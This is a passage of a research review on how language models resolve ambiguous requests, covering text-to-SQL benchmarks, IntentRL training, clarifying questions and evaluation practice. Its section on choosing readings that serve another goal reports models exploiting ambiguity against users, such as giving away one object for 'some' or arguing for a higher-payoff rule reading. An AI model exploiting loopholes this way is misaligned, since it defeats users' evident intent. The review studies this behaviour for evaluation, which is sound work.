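Much of AMBROSIA's remaining loss comes from parsing, the step that turns readings into SQL. Coverage with human-written readings is 49.0%, which suggests that parsing loses about 51 points and missing or badly worded readings lose another 30. This split is rough because 49.0% isn't a strict ceiling. The full system found at least one valid reading for 84.4% of questions, compared with 75.2% with human-written readings, probably because several wordings of the same reading give the parser several attempts.

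Some of the parsing loss also arose because the general-purpose parser had to guess which columns AMBROSIA's gold queries return. A model that Saparina and Lapata fine-tuned to write those queries directly had seen which columns to return in its training data, and it covered 66.4% of the smaller test set. But it covered only 10.2% of AmbiQT.

Restating a question can also lose part of it. Xu and colleagues tried a version of the method on 111 of their own requests, using prompts instead of a trained infilling model to add missing readings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings for 64 requests with a single ordinary prompt, but for only 10 when it first restated each reading as a short question. The restatements tended to drop the requests' other requirements.

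### Rewarding every reading

Saparina and Lapata later trained a single model to do the whole task. Their method, IntentRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model gets the same prompt for labelled readings that they gave GPT-5.4. The score depends only on the answers, so the training data needs no written-out readings.

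In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, they use two rewards. Let A be the set of gold answers, P the set of answers the model gives, and C the number of gold answers that it matches:

Ambiguous question: reward = C / |A| (recall)

Unambiguous question: reward = C / |P| (precision)

If a question has two readings, the reward is ½ for one correct query and 1 for two, and a wrong third query does not lower it. If a question has one reading, the reward is 1 for a single correct query, and adding another query halves it.

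For each question, the model writes 16 replies, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all 16 give the same single reading, they all score ½ and the model learns nothing from that question. The second reading therefore has to appear occasionally before training can reinforce it. If a model gave both readings in 4% of its replies, 48% of groups would contain at least one such reply (1 − 0.96¹⁶). If it gave both in 0.1% of its replies, fewer than 2% of groups would.

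Qwen3 4B Instruct was trained on 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 unambiguous AMBROSIA questions, with the ambiguous ones repeated until they outnumbered the others three to one. The table compares this model with the same model given only instructions, and with a version fine-tuned to imitate gold readings and queries from similarly rebalanced data.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | AMBROSIA, full coverage | AMBROSIA, recall on unambiguous questions | AMBROSIA, precision on unambiguous questions | AmbiQT, full coverage |
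|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate | 58.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 9.1% |
| IntentRL | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% | 49.1% |
| IntentRL without rebalancing | 9.2% | 84.5% | 81.7% | – |

The jump from 3.8% to 74.1% overstates the change in preference, because the model also became much better at writing SQL for AMBROSIA. Beforehand, its recall on unambiguous questions was 22.0% with the instructions for listing readings and about 56% with an ordinary prompt. If errors were independent, a model with 56% recall per reading that attempted both readings of every question would get both right only about a third of the time. The model therefore could not have reached 74.1% without writing better SQL.

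The version without rebalancing answered 84.5% of unambiguous questions correctly, almost as many as the full method, but gave every reading for only 12 of the 131 ambiguous ones. Better SQL was therefore not enough to make the model give every reading. The two versions used the same starting model, questions and rewards, and differed only in the proportions. Of all these experiments, this comparison best separates a model's ability from its tendency to give one reading.

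Without rebalancing, full coverage also fell on Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about short passages, from 61.0% to 15.5%. When Saparina and Lapata restored the three-to-one ratio by removing unambiguous questions instead of repeating ambiguous ones, coverage was 59.4%. The ratio therefore seems to matter more than the number of times the model trains on each ambiguous question.

Their explanation is that unambiguous questions are easier and provide a steady reward for giving a single answer, while ambiguous questions are rare and harder to learn from. The rewards themselves may provide a simpler one. Suppose a model writes perfect SQL but can't tell which questions are ambiguous. If a proportion p of the questions have two readings and the rest have one, its average reward is:

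One query per question: p × ½ + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p/2

Two queries per question: p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = ½ + p/2

Giving two queries scores higher on average than giving one only if p, the share of ambiguous questions, is more than ½. In the original data, p is 30%, so one query scores 0.85 and two score 0.65. After rebalancing, p is 75%, so one query scores 0.625 and two score 0.875. A model that was unsure which questions were ambiguous would therefore learn to give one reading from the original data and two from the rebalanced data, whatever it had preferred before. If this explanation is right, the learned behavior should change abruptly when about half the questions are ambiguous. Testing this would require results at several ratios, but Saparina and Lapata report only two.

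After IntentRL training, the model usually wrote just one query for AMBROSIA's unambiguous questions, so it had not simply learned to write two every time. It also transferred to AmbiQT, which it had never seen, while the imitating model did not, although it too had learned from mostly ambiguous data. Saparina and Lapata conclude that IntentRL teaches general reasoning about ambiguity. The AmbiQT result only partly supports this, since all AmbiQT questions are ambiguous and a model is not penalized for always looking for a second reading. The much larger Qwen3 235B Instruct also reached 38.2% on AmbiQT with instructions alone.

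The gains don't depend on a single model family or on having the model state the readings. IntentRL raised full coverage of AMBROSIA from 2.3% to 69.5% for Gemma 3 4B and from 2.3% to 71.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen reached 71.8% when Saparina and Lapata trained it to list answers without readings. Qwen's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed, so IntentRL did not work by making the model more capable in general.

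### The cost in spurious readings

A model that looks harder for second readings will sometimes find them where there are none. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many answers a model gives to each unambiguous question:

| Answers per unambiguous question | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Abg-CoQA | 1.00 | 2.23 |

On AMBROSIA, rebalancing increased the number of fully covered ambiguous questions by 85 and added about 47 queries across the 309 unambiguous questions. On Abg-CoQA, it increased the number of fully covered ambiguous questions by 56 but added about 1,150 answers across the 932 unambiguous questions, or about 20 for each newly covered question. However, about 80 more of those unambiguous questions were answered correctly.

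The scoring method may explain some of the difference. A program can run a query and check its result exactly. The reward for Abg-CoQA instead depends on how many words an answer shares with the gold answer, so a vague or reworded answer can earn partial credit. The model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as its answer, and it did so more often than the training data justified.

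Infilling has a similar drawback, because the second model can add readings but never remove them. After training on AMBROSIA, the infilling system had 26.3% precision on ambiguous questions, compared with 77.5% for IntentRL.

Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, extra readings are better than silently choosing a wrong one. That seems right when the list is short and a mistake has serious consequences. The argument is less convincing for Abg-CoQA, where 88% of the test questions have one answer and the reader would usually have to pick it out of two or more answers.

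Xu and colleagues suggest a stricter reward, though they have not trained a model with it. A model would get credit for an ambiguous request only if it returned both readings, and would lose credit for each extra reading it returned when a request specified only one. Because each of their ambiguous requests comes with explicit versions, a model couldn't score well by learning that a certain topic or database usually calls for two answers.

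### Where the skew comes from

In *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, Saparina and Lapata attribute models' default readings to patterns in the training text, gaps in knowledge and later training that aligns models with people's preferences. They did not test these explanations, but other experiments provide some evidence on each.

The clearest evidence on the effect of training text comes from small models. In *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, Davis and van Schijndel (2020) studied phrases such as "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced", where either the nephew (the high reading) or the teacher (the low reading) was divorced. They trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on 120,000 sentences of an invented language and controlled how often each attachment occurred. The networks preferred the high reading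 in every test sentence when at least half of the relevant training sentences had high attachment, and the low reading in every test sentence when 40% or fewer did.

A mixture in the training text therefore became a uniform preference, but not necessarily a strong one. Davis and van Schijndel counted a network as preferring whichever reading had the lower surprisal, however small the difference. By this measure, a network that had perfectly learned a 60 to 40 mixture would prefer the same reading every time. It would also give that reading every time under greedy decoding, which always takes the more probable option. Some of the skew in models' answers could come from a modest majority in the training text combined with greedy decoding.

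Training text may also differ from what readers prefer. Spanish speakers tend to choose the high reading, but Davis and van Schijndel found that about 63% of the unambiguous cases in Spanish Wikipedia had the low reading. Networks trained on that text showed either no preference or a preference for the low reading. English networks favoured the low reading, as English speakers do, but did so even in sentences where grammar ruled it out. They seem to have favoured the nearest noun, which happened to match English speakers' preference.

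The "always" in that title does not hold for larger models. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a general preference for high attachment in French and low attachment in English. Models can evidently learn different preferences for different languages, so favouring the nearest noun can't explain all their choices.

Reinforcement learning that accepts only one answer per question could turn a modest preference into an absolute one. Suppose the people who record the correct answers choose reading A for 60% of similar questions and reading B for the rest. Ordinary language-model training penalises a model by −log P for each recorded answer, where P is the probability the model gave that answer, and the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for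 each match with the recorded answer, a model that chose A 60% of the time would average 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 per question, while one that always chose A would average 0.6.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, argue that this kind of reward often narrows a model's answers to the most likely one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to diagnose patients from incomplete descriptions, where several diagnoses could be acceptable. They rewarded one version for giving a single correct diagnosis and another for each correct diagnosis in a list of three.

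| Training and request | Correct diagnoses | Distinct diagnoses | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training, three separate replies | 62% | 62% | 50% |
| Single-answer training, one list of three | 67% | 99% | 42% |
| List training, one list of three | 79% | 100% | 42% |

(For the separate replies, the last column uses one of the three at random.)

The separate replies often repeated a diagnosis, as expected if the model had come to favor one answer. But when asked for a list, the same model gave three different diagnoses almost every time, and slightly more of them were correct, so single-answer training had evidently not erased the alternatives. The lower accuracy of the first diagnosis also appeared before any training on lists, so asking for a list may cause it. These results concern uncertainty about a patient's illness, and models might behave differently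 when choosing between readings of a request.

Single-answer rewards can't be the only cause, since some models were skewed without them. Codegen was trained only to predict code and text, yet Codegen 16B gave most of AmP's attachment sentences the same extreme probability. The IntentRL experiments can't show what causes the skew in large models, because Saparina and Lapata started from a finished model that already tended to give one reading. Their result without rebalancing shows that training on mostly single-answer data can preserve that tendency while the model improves at everything else.

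Models sometimes omit a valid answer because they don't know it. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, and they suggest differences in training data and capacity as possible reasons. But knowledge doesn't fully explain the effect of size. Xu and colleagues looked only at requests for which a model could compute both readings when asked for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for 58% of these requests, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for 31%. GPT-6 Sol returned both for 48%, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna for 15%.

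A more direct test would measure one model's forced-choice probabilities for the same ambiguous requests after each stage of training. If the skew comes mainly from the training text, it should appear before the model learns to follow instructions. If it comes mainly from single-answer rewards, the probabilities should start near the mix of readings in that text and become more extreme as training with those rewards continues.

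## What a skewed choice of reading means for deployed assistants

Suppose 60% of the people who send an ambiguous request mean reading A and the rest mean reading B. An assistant that can give only one answer does best by always choosing A, which satisfies 60% of them. If it matched the users' split by choosing A at random 60% of the time, it would satisfy 52% on average.

With the mixed policy, any user might get the wrong reading, but one who sends the request twice gets two different readings 48% of the time, which is a clue that the request was unclear. With the fixed policy, the same 40% of users get the wrong reading every time, so repeating the request doesn't help them.

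Those users may not notice, because the answer they get is correct for a different question. Separate class lists for each gym are easy to tell from a list of shared classes, but total revenue is a single number whether or not discounts have been subtracted, so that error is harder to spot. There is little evidence on how often people catch such errors. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who can read SQL, and its data could not show whether they notice a plausible but wrong query. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study of clarifying questions, participants rated responses that violated a requirement only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, and the average rating was about 5.5.

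### Why ten identical answers prove little

Developers often run a model several times and treat agreement among the answers as a reason to trust it. If a model picks reading A of an ambiguous request 98% of the time, ten runs will all follow reading A about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). That agreement shows that the model's choice is stable, but not that the user meant A.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why agreement among a model's answers can mislead. They measure the model's error as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true distribution of correct answers and p is the model's distribution. If a question has only one correct answer, the error is −log p(correct answer). A model that spreads its answers widely must therefore have a high error, while concentrating on one answer usually means a low error, provided that the model is accurate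 on average.

Neither link holds when several answers are valid. Take a model that gives A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time, and let p* be the distribution of what users mean:

| Users who mean A | Model's error (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.90 |
| 0% | 3.91 |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows, so no calculation based on the answers alone can distinguish the rows. Tomov and colleagues study questions that stay open however much detail the user adds, such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, but the argument also applies to requests that a clarification would settle.

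Disagreement between a model's answers can also be misleading. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. A model that alternates between them looks unreliable even though it is always right. Across six measures of uncertainty, they found that high uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones.

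Agreement among a model's answers is an unreliable sign of correctness even when the question is unambiguous. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions that each had one correct option. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets.

Models also seem least likely to ask a clarifying question when their preference for one reading is strongest. *ABISS* (2026) tested models in conversations with a simulated database user. On ambiguous questions where at least 90% of the answers given without asking took the same reading, models skipped the clarifying question in 51% of conversations, compared with 22% for other ambiguous questions. One reading may have been more natural in the first group, in which case skipping the question would sometimes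 be sensible. But repeated sampling is also least likely to reveal a second reading of these requests.

### Detecting ambiguity by self-report and by sampling

A developer can look for ambiguity in a request by asking a model what is unclear, or by having it write several queries and checking how they differ. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the VLDB database conference, compares the two methods on 300 tasks with 1,550 annotated ambiguities.

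For self-report, the model read the request and the database description, listed the ambiguities it found and wrote a clarifying question for each. For sampling, it wrote ten different SQL interpretations in one call, then turned the differences between them into clarifying questions in a second call. Another language model then checked which annotated ambiguities the questions covered. The table shows the percentage covered for GLM-4.5-Air, one of four models tested.

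| Ambiguity | Self-report | Sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 61.5% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Which table or column | 87% | 70% | 96% |
| Sort direction | 68% | 49% | 75% |
| Missing values | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| How to join tables | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| Rounding | 5% | 6% | 9% |

Pooling the questions beat either method alone by at least 6 points for the three open models and by 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

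Self-report tends to miss choices that come up only when the model writes the query. One task was to write a function that calculates how much of a vehicle's journey is complete. Self-report led to a question about the format of the result, while sampling led to a question about how to handle a total distance of zero, which would cause a division by zero.

Sampling can't detect a choice that is the same in every query. Often none of the ten queries rounded its results, so there was no difference in rounding to detect. Even when the queries differed, the second call usually didn't produce a question about rounding. Liu and Erdelt suggest that the model treated rounding as cosmetic.

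The sampling prompt requires different interpretations, so their variety is little evidence of what the model would normally choose. Liu and Erdelt also tried ten independent samples, which better reflect the model's ordinary behaviour. GLM's coverage was 61.7%, almost the same as before, but the method took eleven calls instead of two.

Together, the two methods produced about ten questions per request after duplicates were removed, far more than most users would answer. Liu and Erdelt gave these questions as suggestions to an agent that could put about three questions to a simulated user. GLM solved the ambiguous first part of 16.3% of tasks without suggestions, 25.7% with suggestions from self-report, and 25.3% with suggestions from both methods. Most of the extra ambiguities that sampling found were labelled non-critical in the test set, and the agent often ran out of questions before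 reaching them.

On AMBROSIA, where there was no limit on questions, combining the methods did help. Qwen3.5-122B found every reading for 2.5% of ambiguous questions with a simple prompt, 7.2% with self-report and 13.4% with the methods combined. However, the share of its queries that were correct fell from 45.2% to 20.9%, so a user would have to sort through about four wrong queries for every correct one.

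Liu and Erdelt do not report how often either method raises questions about clear requests. Sampling led to at least one question on 98.8–100% of their tasks, so a developer should measure how often it questions clear requests before relying on it.

### Guessing, stating, listing and asking

An assistant that guesses silently takes none of the user's time when it is right. Stating the assumed reading, for example "These are the classes at each gym separately", adds a few words and lets the user object. Some interfaces make objecting easier. DataTone, a charting tool surveyed in *PleaSQLarify* (2026), shows its choices as controls that the user can change.

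Stating the chosen reading helps only if the user sees it in time to correct it. If an agent emails 500 customers and then explains whom it took "recent customers" to mean, the user can no longer stop the emails.

Listing several readings with their answers avoids another round of conversation. Saparina and Lapata recommend it for up to about five readings and suggest that asking the user may work better when there are more. Prompted models often leave readings out, but training can help, as it did with IntentRL. *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question* describes another trained system, which gave every reading for 72.6% of AmbiQT's questions after training on only 300 examples. Listing works for information but not for most actions, since an agent can't both delete a file and keep it.

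Asking takes the user's time before any work is done, but it is the only one of the four options that gives the assistant new information before it acts. In *Is That Clear?*, participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied than those who didn't, and reported less need to double-check the response. Trust in the assistant and the mental effort of judging its response did not differ significantly. Participants rated the responses about equally useful with and without the questions, and feeling less need to check is an advantage only if the response is right.

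### When a question is worth asking

Let w be the probability that the assistant's reading is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and a the cost of asking. The assistant should ask if:

w × C > a

Suppose a manager asks what activities each gym offers, and 40% of managers would mean only the activities that all the gyms share. Answering a clarifying question takes half a minute. If she only wants to read the answer on her screen, a misreading means spending about a minute rephrasing the request. The expected loss from answering without asking is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 minutes, less than the half minute a question takes, so the assistant should answer and state its reading. If she will use the answer to make a poster that takes 20 minutes to redo, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

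The rule fails if w comes from the model's own preference. A model that chooses separate lists 98% of the time might set w at 0.02. The expected loss for the poster would then appear to be 0.4 minutes, so the assistant would not ask. The developer has to estimate w from what users mean, for example by recording which reading they choose when the assistant asks.

The rule also assumes that asking always resolves the ambiguity. If asking resolves it only a fraction f of the time, the assistant should ask when f × w × C > a. The left side is a simple case of the value of information in decision theory, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966.

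Recent systems estimate the value of asking a clarifying question for each request. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weighed the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares simulated results of acting with and without the user's answer. On ambiguous questions and household tasks, this method got better results with fewer questions than choosing the question that would reduce uncertainty most.

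A clarifying question can reduce uncertainty without being useful. In an example from *AskWise* (2026), a user asks for total revenue, and one pending order has no recorded amount. If the user wants only completed orders, the total is $100 regardless of the missing amount. An assistant that asked about the amount first might make the user look up the amount of an order that doesn't count. *AskWise* avoids this by running alternative queries and asking about a choice only if changing it alone would change the answer.

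### What happens when database assistants ask

*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request before writing a query. GPT-4o looks for seven types of ambiguity and writes a multiple-choice question about each one it finds. In one example, the user wants the number of drivers who were "ranked 2" and were born after the Vietnam War ended. The user chooses whether the end of the war means a date or a year, and which column contains the rank. The system then rewrites the request, checks it again for ambiguity and passes it to an existing text-to-SQL system.

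The existing system wrote the right query for 17 of 40 ambiguous requests (42.5%) on its own and for 37 (92.5%) with AmbiSQL. All 40 were chosen to fit AmbiSQL's categories, so this is closer to a demonstration than a test of what users would ask. Of the ambiguities AmbiSQL flagged, 87.2% were genuine, compared with 83.9% of those it flagged about the database. It found 89.1% of the ambiguities that annotators had marked.

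False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in everyday use, where many requests are clear. If 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and an assistant recognises 89 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the clear ones, it asks 179 questions, about half of them unnecessary. At half a minute each, the questions take users about 90 minutes. If the assistant would otherwise have misread 40% of the 89, asking prevents about 36 mistakes, so it saves time overall only if a mistake wastes more than about two and a half minutes on average. A detector that flagged most clear requests, as Llama 3 70B did on AMBROSIA, would take up much more of users' time.

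Prompting a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't reliably solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng instead train a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the request needed clarification.

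Agents can also stop asking too soon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) required text-to-SQL agents to ask a set number of questions before submitting a query. Agents wrote more correct queries when they asked more questions, but each additional question helped less. When agents had to ask two questions, most of their questions were about annotated ambiguities, so a limit of two or three may be a reasonable starting point for similar tasks.

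An assistant also needs a plan for when the user can't clarify a request. *ABISS* includes questions that the database can't answer, and its simulated user refuses to clarify them. Asking for clarification apparently made models more likely to guess on these questions. After asking, they ended by writing a query in 51% of conversations, compared with only 24% of the same questions when they had to respond at once.

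All these results come from test sets or simulated users. The closest evidence to real use is *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), in which physicians used an assistant to query health records. The assistant asked for clarification 24.8% of the time when physicians wrote their own questions, compared with 1.8% for highly specific questions prepared in advance. Some of the clarifications may have been unnecessary, but the gap suggests that tests with carefully written questions can badly underestimate how often an assistant will face ambiguity. Many of the ambiguities in the physicians' questions were about how to match a clinical concept to the recorded data, which even a carefully worded question may leave unclear. The physicians' anxiety scores were low with and without the clarifying questions.

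### Choosing the reading that serves another goal

A model may prefer one reading out of fixed linguistic habit, or it may choose whichever reading suits another goal it has been given. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested for the second possibility in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by giving models instructions that conflicted with a user's request.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B acted as an agent that had to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. It gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). It did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always correctly answered more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request.

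A second experiment distinguishes habit from exploitation more clearly. It uses rules of the form "A and B or C", which have the same ambiguity as AmP's "the man drank and ate or swam". One card game awards 10 points for a card with a diamond shape and a white background or the letter H, and 90 points for any other card. The player's card has a heart shape, a black background and an H. The player gets 10 points if the rule means "(diamond and white) or H" and 90 if it means "diamond and (white or H)".

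Claude 3.7 Sonnet first calculated that it had earned 10 points. It then noted that it had to get as many points as possible and argued for the reading that gave it 90.

One such choice could still be a habit, so Choi and colleagues paired each game with a version in which the two payoffs were swapped. A model that always groups the words in the same way gets the higher payoff in one version and the lower payoff in the other. A model that exploits the ambiguity switches readings and gets the higher payoff both times. The payoff score below runs from 0 for always getting the lower payoff to 100 for always getting the higher one:

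| Imaginary model | Share of "(A and B) or C" | Payoff score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 100% | 50 |
| Random choice | 50% | 50 |
| Full exploitation | 50% | 100 |

The exploiting model has no skew by the measure used for AMBROSIA, because it chooses each reading half the time. A balanced share therefore doesn't show that a model is following the user's intention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest payoff score of the three commercial models, but its score was well short of 100. All three correctly predicted that the opponent would want them to get fewer points, and they followed the rules in at least 93% of unambiguous games.

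Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when the rule was a tax law, but those results are harder to interpret. Many of the larger models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less tax, so they may not have treated the lower rate as conflicting with what the government wanted.

The models in these experiments got their goals from their instructions, so the results don't show that they had goals of their own. The models are also old by now. But companies give assistants similar instructions. If a shop told its assistant to keep refunds low, a customer who asked for a refund on "some of the damaged items" might get one for a single item. That would follow the shop's instruction and fit the literal words of the request, so a test that accepted any valid reading would miss the problem.

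### What an evaluation should disclose

Before deployment, an evaluation should report how often the assistant chose each reading, separately for each type of ambiguity, and how many valid answers the figures are based on. It should say what people meant by the same requests, or state that nobody measured this. A useful entry for the gym assistant might read:

On 200 ambiguous requests containing "each", the assistant gave 180 valid answers without asking a clarifying question, and 166 of them (92%) listed classes separately for each gym. In a survey, 60% of gym managers wanted separate lists. The assistant stated which reading it had chosen in 45 of the 180 answers. It asked a clarifying question on 12 of the 200 ambiguous requests and on 9 of 300 clear ones.

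These numbers are invented, but a company could see from them that the assistant gives many managers a reading they didn't want and rarely tells them which one it chose. The evaluation should also report how often the assistant succeeds when a request explicitly states each reading, so that readers can tell whether it prefers one reading or can't write the query for the other.

The results apply only to the model version, instructions and decoding settings tested, so the evaluators should record all three. At least some of the test requests should come from the people who will use the assistant, in their own words. If the assistant can take actions, the evaluators should report which ones it takes without confirming its reading of the request, and what it does when a user can't answer a clarifying question. If the assistant's instructions include a goal that could conflict with a user's,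 the evaluators should test pairs of requests in which that goal favours opposite readings, and report how often the assistant switched readings.
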